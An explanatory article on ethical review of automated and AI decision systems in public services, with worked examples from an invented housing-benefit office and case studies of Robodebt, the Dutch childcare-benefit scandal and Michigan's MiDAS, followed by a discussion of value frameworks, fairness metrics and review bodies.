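# Ethical review of AI in public services and the requirement to keep a human alternative

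## What do ethical review and a human alternative mean in a public service?

Public bodies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a permit and whom to investigate. An automated decision system is any software that makes an official decision about a person or helps an official make one. Such systems range from a short list of fixed rules to machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases. Ethical review is a structured check, before and during use, of whether a system fits the values and duties of the public body using it. A human alternative is a person who makes the decision, can overrule the software, reconsiders the result, or serves people at a counter or by telephone.

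Ethical review examines an AI system as a whole, often before it affects any member of the public, while a human alternative deals with individual cases. A system that passes a careful review can still get a tenant's rent wrong. An official can correct that tenant's case, but this doesn't fix the same problem for other people.

### What sets a public service apart

A tenant who needs housing benefit, a payment towards the rent for people on low incomes, has only one office to apply to. If its automated service is bad, the tenant cannot go elsewhere as a shopper could, so the office lacks the usual commercial pressure of losing customers. The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, guidance for public servants last updated in December 2025, names welfare benefits and passports as services for which people have no alternative. It says consent can justify using personal data in these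 services only in exceptional circumstances, because someone who cannot refuse has not freely agreed.

A public body must also use the powers legislation gives it for the purposes that legislation sets. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness among the principles of administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions. Procedural fairness means, roughly, that people learn the case against them and can answer it before someone with an open mind. Reasons help them do this. A tenant told only that "the system" stopped her payment cannot point to the fact it got wrong. How full a hearing the law requires, and how detailed the reasons must be, depends on the country and what is at stake.

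These duties are older than computers, and some software makes them hard to meet. An official can explain why they refused someone, but a person can learn very little about the reasons from a risk score of 83 alone. The UK Government holds a public body responsible for every decision that an algorithm assists, even if a supplier built the algorithm.

### Four kinds of system, and how each goes wrong

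Fixed rules apply the same written conditions to every case, such as reducing an award by a set amount when weekly income passes a certain figure. When the result is wrong, either the rule is faulty or someone has entered a wrong fact. A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer to everyone in the same position. The UK framework gives the example of an automated eligibility form that excludes people because it doesn't allow for their living situation or type of identification. A fault like that can harm many people at once, but anyone who can read the rule has a fair chance of finding it.

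A predictive score uses the outcomes of past cases to estimate how likely something is. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one on new requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Counsel's *Good decision making*, DWP trained the model on past fraudulent claims, and staff review the claims that score above a threshold. Even a score that is accurate for a group can be wrong about a person in it. If 30 of every 100 claims with a given score contain an error, the other 70 do not, and the score can't distinguish between them. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also sends more honest claimants to review. The training records include only fraud that was detected, so groups that investigators watched closely can look riskier than they are.

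Generative chatbots and drafting tools run on large language models, which compose text by predicting likely words. Their characteristic failure is hallucination, where they produce a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in their sources. A chatbot may tell a tenant they have six weeks to reply when the rules allow a month, and the error will read just like a correct answer. The UK framework warns that the size and complexity of these models can make it impossible to trace why a particular hallucination happened. A developer therefore cannot simply find and correct the faulty line, as they could in a system built on written rules.

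Agents carry out tasks, choosing the steps as they go. An agent told to update a tenant's file might open her records, compare them with her payslips, change a figure and send a letter. Like other software, it can misapply a rule or hallucinate a fact. A chatbot's wrong sentence does harm only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can send a wrong payment before anyone has read its output. A misreading at an early step also carries through to later ones.

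Real products mix these kinds. An agent may use a score, and a score may trigger a fixed rule ("above 80, ask for payslips"), so a reviewer has to ask about each part as well as the whole product.

The people who use the software also make mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it, known from aviation and monitoring work. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. In a benefits office, a caseworker might approve an unflagged claim with an obvious arithmetic error, or stop a payment because the system flagged it, even though payslips in the file show that the flag is wrong.

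Overworked staff can appear to trust the software too much. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. It adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. An office that gives staff only four minutes for each file will not fix the problem by training them to distrust the software.

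### An invented housing-benefit office

This example uses an invented office, though similar tools are in use. The office pays housing benefit to 6,000 households. Each month, a fraud score ranks all the claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent or wrong, and staff have time to review the top 100. A chatbot on the website answers questions about rules and deadlines. A drafting tool turns caseworkers' notes into decision letters, which the caseworkers sign. Only a caseworker can stop a payment.

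One of the tenants is 70 and works a few shifts in a shop, so her pay changes from week to week. Irregular earnings often went with wrong awards in the past, so the score places her claim in the top 100. The office writes to ask her for payslips within a month. She asks the chatbot how long she has, and it answers six weeks. When the month is up, a caseworker suspends her benefit. The drafting tool produces a letter saying that she failed to report a change of job. Nothing in her file supports that, but the caseworker has forty more letters to get through and signs it.

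Ethical review could have caught parts of this early. An impact assessment, the written form of such a review, records who may be harmed, how badly, and what the public body will do about it. Here it would have identified people with irregular pay, described what can happen to them if they miss a rent payment, and committed the office to a remedy, perhaps a telephone call before any suspension. Under the UK framework, public bodies should assess a project's effect on equality before they decide to start it, while they implement it and afterwards.

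An AI register, or inventory, is a published list of the AI systems that a government uses. If the scoring tool had been listed in one, the tenant's adviser could have learned that a score existed. High-impact AI is the US federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Both approaches depend on someone noticing that a tool for ranking files also affects people's rent.

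Review of a system already in use can be superficial. Reading, a town in southern England, has sorted benefit claims by risk since 2010 to decide how to check the evidence behind them, and its audit committee examines the policy each year. The minutes of Reading Borough Council's *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme* item for 2025/26 record that councillors asked whether the high-risk group contained proportionally more fraud than the low-risk group, which is a basic test of a risk score. The manager said she would need to look at the data. The committee noted the continued use of the process and asked to receive the answer later. The council had withheld the policy from publication as exempt information, which made it harder for outsiders to ask the same question.

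### Four forms of human alternative

Promises about automated systems often amount to "a human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (2026) says that what such oversight means has been examined too little, and notes that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, insists that human input be meaningful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common set of more exact terms. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance.

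Officials hold all these positions, however. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) rightly objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and pays little attention to the person affected. A supervisor who watches a dashboard is of little use to the tenant with the suspended benefit. She needs to know whether anyone can change her result and how to reach them. She has four things to ask for.

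A human decision is one that a person makes, even if software did preparatory work. An override is an official's power to reject the system's output and put a different result into effect. A human appeal is a person's reconsideration of an automated decision. A human channel is a way to reach the service through a person or on paper, such as a counter, a telephone line or the post.

A service can have a human decision without an override, or the reverse. In the invented office, a caseworker ordered the suspension, so the tenant had a human decision, at least on paper. The caseworker also had an override if the software and his manager let him drop the flag and close the file, but not if the case stayed open until he entered a result that the system accepted. If the office had let the software suspend payments by itself, a supervisor might still have had an override in the power to restore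 them. The tenant could not use that power herself and would have to find someone to ask.

The claimant has to start an appeal herself, and it comes late, perhaps after the rent has fallen due. If she can lodge it only through an online form, she has an appeal but no human channel. She could equally have a human channel but no appeal, if a clerk at a counter only types her answers into the same software. According to *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy*, Test Valley Borough Council's page for claimants in its English district, people who cannot complete a review form online can telephone for a paper one. This helps people without internet access but does not change the deadline, and the council suspends the claim of anyone who does not complete the review within a month.

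The UK framework includes parts of all four, in different chapters. It tells public bodies to avoid fully automating decisions that could significantly affect people and to have a person make the final decision. It calls for ways to intervene and to contest a result, and it recommends telephone support or paper forms "where possible". It also acknowledges that staff typically cannot review every chatbot reply. In that case, it suggests weighing the risks against the benefits, then either not using the chatbot or giving people easy access to a human agent when it fails.

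For any of these to work, human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the person has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains some of these requirements in practical terms. Competence comes from training that includes cases known to be wrong. Authority means that officials are not penalized for overriding the system, even in a workplace that measures staff by how many files they clear. Information means seeing, when making the decision, how confident the system is, what drove its output and what its limits are. The caseworker with forty letters to go had the authority and probably the competence to correct the tenant's letter, but not the time.

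In the invented office, review and human intervention can enter at these points:

| Point in the process | What review can check | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| The office plans to buy a tool | Whether it needs the tool, and whom the tool may harm | Managers can change or drop the plan |
| The score ranks the claims | Whether flagged claims contain more errors than others, and which groups it flags most | A caseworker can reject a flag before any letter goes out (override) |
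| The tenant asks the chatbot a question | How often its answers are wrong, and on which subjects | Staff can answer at a counter or by telephone (human channel) |
| A payment may stop | Whether caseworkers have the time and authority to disagree with the score | A caseworker weighs the evidence and decides (human decision) |
| The tool drafts the letter | Whether letters match the files | The caseworker can reject the draft and send a different letter (override) |
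| The tenant disputes the result | How many challenges succeed, and why | Another official reconsiders the case (human appeal) |

### Why a system that only advises still matters

The fraud score matters even though a caseworker makes every decision that costs anybody money, because it determines which 100 of the 6,000 files he opens. That is why Canada's federal rules cover software that only gives an officer a score or a summary.

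British housing benefit works in much this way. Councils pay it, and DWP funds them to re-examine claims under the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative. According to DWP's 2021 guidance, *Appendix A Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative frequently asked questions*, a DWP model gives claims a risk score, and councils with fewer high-risk cases than their funding covers should consider moving on to the next highest scores. The ranking therefore guides which claims councils re-examine even after the high-risk ones run out. DWP was still funding the scheme in 2025/26, according to its circular *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2025).

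Test Valley Borough Council tells claimants that being selected for a review is not an accusation. But a review still imposes a burden, often on people whose awards were correct, and claimants who miss the deadline face suspension of their awards. In the scheme's pilot, two of every three high-risk cases that councils reviewed involved a wrong amount. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) uses figures the group obtained from DWP, which show a wrong amount in only one in three cases after three years of use. The Guardian reported that officials had spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money.

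Those numbers support a complaint that the model performed worse than promised, but they do not by themselves show that the score is useless. If one claim in ten were wrong across the whole caseload, a model that was right about one in three of the claims it flagged would be considerably better than picking files at random. If one in three were wrong across the whole caseload, the model would add nothing. Reading's councillors wanted this same comparison.

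A risk flag can harm a claimant without any formal decision against them. The Week's *Councils use algorithms to decide welfare claims* reports that people in North Tyneside, in north-east England, waited longer for their payments because software from the credit-rating company TransUnion had marked low-risk claims as high-risk. Other councils still use risk scores. In Oxfordshire, a committee approved Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2026) for 2026/27.

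Files that caseworkers never open are harder to study. Suppose another tenant who claims from the hypothetical office has been underpaid for a year because somebody mistyped her rent, and her claim ranks 4,000th. No caseworker will see her score, so none will reject it. She could appeal if she knew that something was wrong.

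## What went wrong when public bodies automated decisions about people?

The housing-benefit office is invented, but real schemes in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan went wrong in some of the same ways and did far more damage. Inquiries, auditors and courts later examined all three. Australia and Michigan used software to decide that people were in debt or guilty of fraud, without any official reading the file. In the Netherlands, parents fared no better even though officials handled their files.

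### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used between 2015 and 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. DHS compared the earnings people had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, it had made this comparison for years, but only to pick files worth checking. The Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison had produced about 300,000 mismatches a year, and that staff had investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay details.

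Under Robodebt, DHS expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. This was possible only because it stopped checking with employers and left people to prove the tax office's figure wrong. If someone didn't reply, or confirmed the yearly total, the software divided that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole financial year. But the law based each benefit payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight.

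An example with simplified, invented benefit rules shows the effect. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a packing shed from July to December. Then the shifts stop, and she claims benefit from January to June. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings in any of the 13 fortnights on benefit.

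| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Pay per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over the 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$5,850 |

Her pay for the year is A$26,000 in both columns. DHS also added a 10% penalty in many cases, which would raise her bill to A$6,435 for a benefit she was fully entitled to.

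Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford found that few benefit recipients with earnings do. The share with a stable income over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments, according to Austaxpolicy's summary of his evidence to the later public inquiry. Glenn noted that averaging sometimes worked in a person's favour, but that doesn't make it a valid way to prove that a particular person owes money.

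The public inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. It reported in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The Royal Commission found that in late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. So a briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the scheme would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

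The omission was partly deliberate. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It did not refer either case to prosecutors because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial.

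The expected savings also depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. DHS left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it told officers to direct callers back to the website. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, so DHS had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. In September 2016 it went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, without properly evaluating the pilots and before any recipient had tested the screens. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of everyone who had gone through the online system.

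Yet putting staff back in the process would not have been enough. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, Department of Human Services employees applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches. They were instructed to accept the tax office's figure when the person concerned did not reply.

Several outside checks failed too. The Ombudsman investigated after a wave of complaints, and in April 2017 Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". That was a very weak standard, because the department had stopped collecting the information. He also rejected claims of a 20% error rate because the figure was only the share of cases in which DHS contacted someone and then raised no debt. He was right about that, but the figure also couldn't show whether the remaining debts were correct. Ministers cited his report for years as proof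 that the scheme was lawful.

Some people won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members held that an average could not by itself prove a debt. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's pay, so appeals to a human corrected individual debts without changing the rule that produced them. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few outsiders could notice the pattern.

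Two court cases ended the practice. One claimant, Deanna Amato, had worked full-time for half a financial year and then studied, but the software spread her wages over all twelve months. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped relying on it alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. In June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, and the total cost to the government passed A$2.4 billion.

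Robodebt's first fault was that it lacked legal authority. A review before launch found this, but officials kept the result from the ministers who had to decide. DHS had investigated about 20,000 files a year by the old method, and testing the averaging rule on a few hundred of them would also have shown how often it produced a false debt. People also had no one they could reach, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support, published business rules and a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

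### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. Between 2005 and 2019, it wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded the money back. The estimate when the scandal broke was that this had happened to about 26,000 parents. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, led to the government's resignation in January 2021.

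From 2013 the administration used software called a risk classification model to help choose whom to investigate. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on how closely it resembled the incorrect ones, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

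Amnesty International found in its 2021 investigation *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials who received flagged files did not learn why the model had flagged them. Suppose two files have the same high score, one because the family claims for an unusual number of hours and the other largely because the mother is not a Dutch citizen. The official would know only that both are suspect, and would begin reading with that in mind.

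The model was only one cause of the wrongful accusations, however. They began years before it was introduced, and officials also opened investigations without needing a score from it. In one case that began in 2014, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it, before establishing whether any particular family had done something wrong.

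The all-or-nothing recovery rule caused most of the financial damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a family that could not show it had paid its full share had no right to any allowance for the year. For example, a family with a bill of €14,000 and an allowance of €12,000 had to pay €2,000. If it could prove only €1,500 of that, the administration reclaimed all €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have taken back a few hundred euros.

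The administration often treated such families as fraudsters too. From 2012, an incorrectly completed form or an underpaid contribution was enough for this, dual nationality counted as suspicious, and parents lost their allowance without being told why (NL Times, 2020). The committee found that a fraud investigation could start from "an administrative error without malicious intent" (quoted by the Associated Press). The administration demanded tens of thousands of euros and refused debt relief to many of the people who needed it most (Dutch News, 2023). According to NL Times (2024), authorities also took hundreds of children from their homes because of the scandal.

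People were present at every stage, but they did not distinguish a missing signature from an attempt to steal. They gave no reasons for their decisions, so parents had to guess what they needed to disprove. They also demanded full repayment from families for whom it was plainly ruinous.

Part of the explanation is that many of those involved thought the law left no choice. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. This is one reason the committee counted judges among those responsible, along with ministers, civil servants and parliament (Dutch News, *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). Parliament had also wanted a hard line on fraud after gangs were caught abusing Dutch allowances in 2013. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024 that stricter legislation had led agencies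 to punish innocent mistakes, while budget cuts and digital services had left less help for people who struggled with forms.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the administration, wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Renske Leijten, a member of parliament who campaigned for the families, argued in an interview with Dutch News (2020) that officials had systematically missed the red flags and that a few bad individuals could not explain the failure. Palmen's memo supports her argument, since in this instance an official had reported the problem and the administration still did not correct it.

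The reviewing officials' role did not meet the definition of meaningful human involvement. They had too little information, because they could see that an application had been flagged but not why. They also had too little authority, at least as they and the courts understood the law. An official could override a flag by finding the application correct, but nobody could reduce a crushing repayment to the amount actually in dispute.

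A review before launch could have caught the nationality input, which would have appeared on a list of the model's variables. It is less certain that a review would have caught the recovery rule, because the rule was older than the model and separate from it, and a technical audit could have missed it. A reviewer would have had to ask what happens to a family after it is flagged. That question is closer to the human-rights assessment for algorithms that the Dutch government later adopted than to a technical audit.

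The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but in February 2024 many were still waiting for effective compensation, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). Sandra Palmen has been the minister in charge of redress since December 2024, apart from a short break in 2025.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and looked for signs of fraud. When it found a conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a claimant who didn't answer within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their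 benefits ended. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment, plus interest.

MiDAS made fraud findings against claimants without human backup until 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. Since then, only trained staff have been allowed to decide that a claimant committed fraud.

Accounts of the case often say that the computer was wrong 93% of the time and that decisions involving staff were wrong 44% of the time. These figures come from two different reviews by the state itself.

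| Review of fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016, computer only (partial) | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, some staff involvement (interim) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, computer only (final) | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, computer and then an investigator (final) | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only the first batch of computer-only findings that the agency rechecked. The fair comparison is between the final figures of 85% and 44%, which appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the final total includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer-only findings it reviewed afterwards, which would explain the lower overall rate. Another figure in circulation, 92%, comes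 from a state audit which found that appeals had upheld only 8% of fraud findings, but people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

The agency stated that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, though here the agency was judging its own record. The distinction matters to someone facing a fourfold penalty, because a person who made an honest mistake has to repay only the overpayment.

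Some of the gap between 85% and 44% may reflect the value of having a person involved. But nobody assigned the cases at random, and those that went to an investigator may have contained stronger evidence from the start. Controlled experiments on human reviewers are a better guide to the effect of human involvement. The 44% is more striking than the gap, as it amounts to nearly 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew although an investigator had been involved.

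The interim review in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) found that wage averaging was the main reason for reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked through January and lost the job in February would appear to have been earning in March while claiming benefits. Robodebt made the same error on a larger scale. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which it might have done before accusing them.

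Until August 2015, no one could override a MiDAS finding before it took effect, and claimants often did not get a proper notice to respond to. In 2016 the state's auditor found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that poor notices also made people miss the appeal deadline.

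A trial before launch could have exposed most of this. The agency could have run the software on a sample of the cases its staff had decided in earlier years, asked experienced investigators to read every finding of fraud, and counted how many they would approve. It could also have asked the Department of Labor whether quarterly averages could prove fraud, which would have taken even less work.

After reviews covering 49,910 people, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began refunding US$20.8 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle the case. In December 2023 the agency was still only planning to replace the software, according to its announcement *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

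### What the three cases share

None of these systems used generative AI. Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules, and the Dutch model produced a predictive score. The most damaging faults (using average pay instead of actual pay, and demanding full repayment for a partial shortfall) were simple enough that anyone willing to explain them to a claimant could have done so in a minute.

In each scheme, the public body held missing replies or records against the person. In Australia an unanswered letter led to a debt, in Michigan an unanswered questionnaire could lead to a finding of fraud, and in the Netherlands failing to prove a payment meant losing a year's allowance. This shifted the work of investigation from an office with legal powers to individuals who had none, and often to those least able to do it. It also made the schemes look more successful than they were, because the cases of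 people who never received the letter, or gave up, were counted as undisputed debts and frauds.

Adding staff did not reliably help, since they worked under the same rules as the software. Examples are the 100,000 mismatches that DHS employees processed by hand, the Dutch repayment demands and Michigan's quarterly averages. To make a difference, officials would have needed permission to ask whether the rule itself was right, or at least to telephone the claimant before applying it.

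Claimants sometimes found it close to impossible to provide the evidence requested. In Robodebt letters, DHS asked people to account for earnings from as long as five years before. When the scheme began, DHS was telling people on its website to keep their payslips for six months.

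## Which values is an AI system checked against, and who does the checking?

A Dutch official who reclaimed €12,000 from a family because €500 was missing could cite a rule and a court decision supporting it. A reviewer who thinks the official was wrong needs a standard independent of that rule.

### Where the values come from

Most of these standards come from law. Administrative law requires public bodies to act lawfully, give people a fair hearing and, often, give reasons. Human rights law adds a test of proportionality. When a public body interferes with someone's home, privacy or family life, it has to show that the interference was necessary and that the harm is proportionate to the aim. Taking back a whole year's allowance over €500 would be hard to defend under that test. In Britain, the Public Sector Equality Duty obliges public bodies to consider how their work affects people who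 share characteristics such as age, disability or race.

In 1995 a British committee under the judge Lord Nolan drew up the Seven Principles of Public Life for people who work in public bodies: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. In 2019 the same body, the Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL), began a review of whether public standards would hold up as software took over parts of officials' work. It concluded that the principles didn't need rewriting but that AI put openness, accountability and objectivity under strain, and it repeated this in the 2024 update of *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*. Openness suffers when the public can't find out that a tool exists. In 2020, most of what outsiders knew about the British government's AI came from freedom of information requests and what the committee called "indecipherable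 procurement data".

A public body's own mission is another source of values. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. Its stated core aim is to help the service "get the best care to people, fast, while ensuring value for the taxpayer". A reviewer can test an AI tool against each part of that aim, and may well find that the tool helps with one part and harms another.

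These sources don't have equal force. A tenant can challenge an unlawful decision in court, but she can't sue a council for lacking leadership.

### A British list and an American one

The UK Government has tried to give project teams a single list of values in its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which has seven principles: transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Only the first three were in the previous version, from 2020. According to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), the framework's team took feedback from over 100 users across government and worked with outside experts and civil society groups. The largest group consulted was therefore staff who would apply the framework, rather than the people affected by the AI systems.

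The values only partly overlap with Nolan's list. Openness appears as transparency, and objectivity appears mainly as fairness. Integrity and honesty have no direct counterpart, presumably because they describe people rather than projects.

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights lists five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". It therefore gives human alternatives the same status as privacy, whereas the British framework has no separate principle for them.

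*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how the Blueprint, which was not binding, fed into a binding memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies under President Biden in March 2024. A year later, the Trump administration replaced it with a memorandum that gave bias and equity a lower priority but kept much of the rest. Some values on an official list are therefore political choices that can change after an election, while a duty in a statute lasts until the legislature repeals it.

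### Turning fairness into a number

"Be fair" is too vague for a project team to check, so the UK Government advises teams to first define what fairness means for their tool. Where a tool gives access to something, such as research grants, the proportion of each group that benefits may matter most. Where it flags suspect claims, the government suggests comparing error rates between groups.

In the invented housing-benefit office, a tenant with a correct award may lose her rent money because of an unnecessary review, and even the review itself is a harm. The team checks whether this happens to some groups more than others. It looks at tenants with irregular pay because they are likely to be harmed in this way. It also checks whether irregular pay is a proxy, meaning data that correlates closely with something else, such as age or disability.

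The office's existing files can't answer the question, because caseworkers have opened only the flagged ones. To estimate how many tenants the score rightly left alone, somebody has to check a random sample of the unflagged claims too. Suppose the office does this after a year in which it has flagged 1,200 different households, and arrives at these estimates:

| | Irregular pay | Steady pay |
|---|---|---|
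| All claims | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Claims with a correct award | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Claims with a wrong award | 300 | 500 |
| Flagged, and the award was wrong | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged, but the award was correct | 360 | 360 |
| Share of flags that found an error | 40% | 40% |
| Share of wrong awards that the score flagged | 80% | 48% |
| Share of correct awards that the score flagged | 30% | 9% |

A tenant with irregular pay and a correct award has a 30% chance of an unnecessary review, compared with 9% for a tenant with steady pay. The supplier could still call this score fair, because in both groups 40% of flagged claims and one in 15 unflagged claims are wrong.

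Part of that gap is unavoidable because tenants with irregular pay have twice as many wrong awards for every correct one (300 to 1,200, against 500 to 4,000 in the other group). Even if flags were equally reliable in both groups and caught the same share of errors, the score would flag correct awards at twice the rate in the irregular-pay group. The rest of the gap arises because the score catches 80% of the errors in that group and 48% in the other. Unless wrong awards are equally common in both groups, a score that makes mistakes can't have all three percentages equal across them, so the team has to say which it cares about most.

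For a fraud flag, the government's suggestion points to the last two rows. The team should then write down a limit before it sees the results, and name a person who must act if the results exceed it. The government requires every project to have a senior responsible owner who answers for its risks, and that official is a natural choice. The owner might drop the variable that measures changes in pay, have staff telephone these tenants instead of sending a letter, or stop using the score.

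The team can check accountability the same way, by finding out who can reverse a suspension, how many days a reversal takes and how many tenants have obtained one.

### Who judges

The project team usually does the first check. The UK Government expects teams to work through its framework together and record their answers in a self-assessment tool. Team members know the system best, but their work would go to waste if they rejected it.

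A board of senior staff may sit above them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024) is a guide to help managers and staff in one department, Business and Trade, decide which AI tools to adopt. A board can refuse money or approval, which gives it more power than most outside reviewers have. But its members answer to the leaders who want the savings. Robodebt's legal problem came to light inside government, but officials then left it out of the proposal for Cabinet.

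Regulators provide external scrutiny, but their resources vary. In 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked 49 regulators how they were adapting to AI, and 25 replied. Almost all of those 25 were reviewing how they worked, but the Office of Rail and Road had changed nothing, partly citing a lack of in-house skills.

Some public bodies also set up ethics committees of outsiders. West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had one since 2019. The committee gives independent advice on the work of the force's data analysis laboratory, under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). It advises the chief constable and the commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, but they make the decisions.

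The committee's advice has sometimes changed projects. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) reports that a project on knife crime examined wider social and economic causes after the committee advised it to. The same minutes record a concern about how officers would use the results, since a heavy increase in stop and search could do harm even if the analysis was sound.

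In 2020 a committee member asked for outside lawyers to look at a project on modern slavery, because the legal advice seemed to come from inside the police. In reply, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) confirmed that the advice came from the joint legal service of two forces, and added that it was "not clear what is to be gained" by seeking another opinion. A second opinion would have offered independence, which is the reason for having an outside committee.

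In March 2024 the chair of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's ethics committee asked whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings. *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) records a suggestion that the committee raise this with the force. Advisers have less influence if the people who can act on their advice don't attend the meetings.

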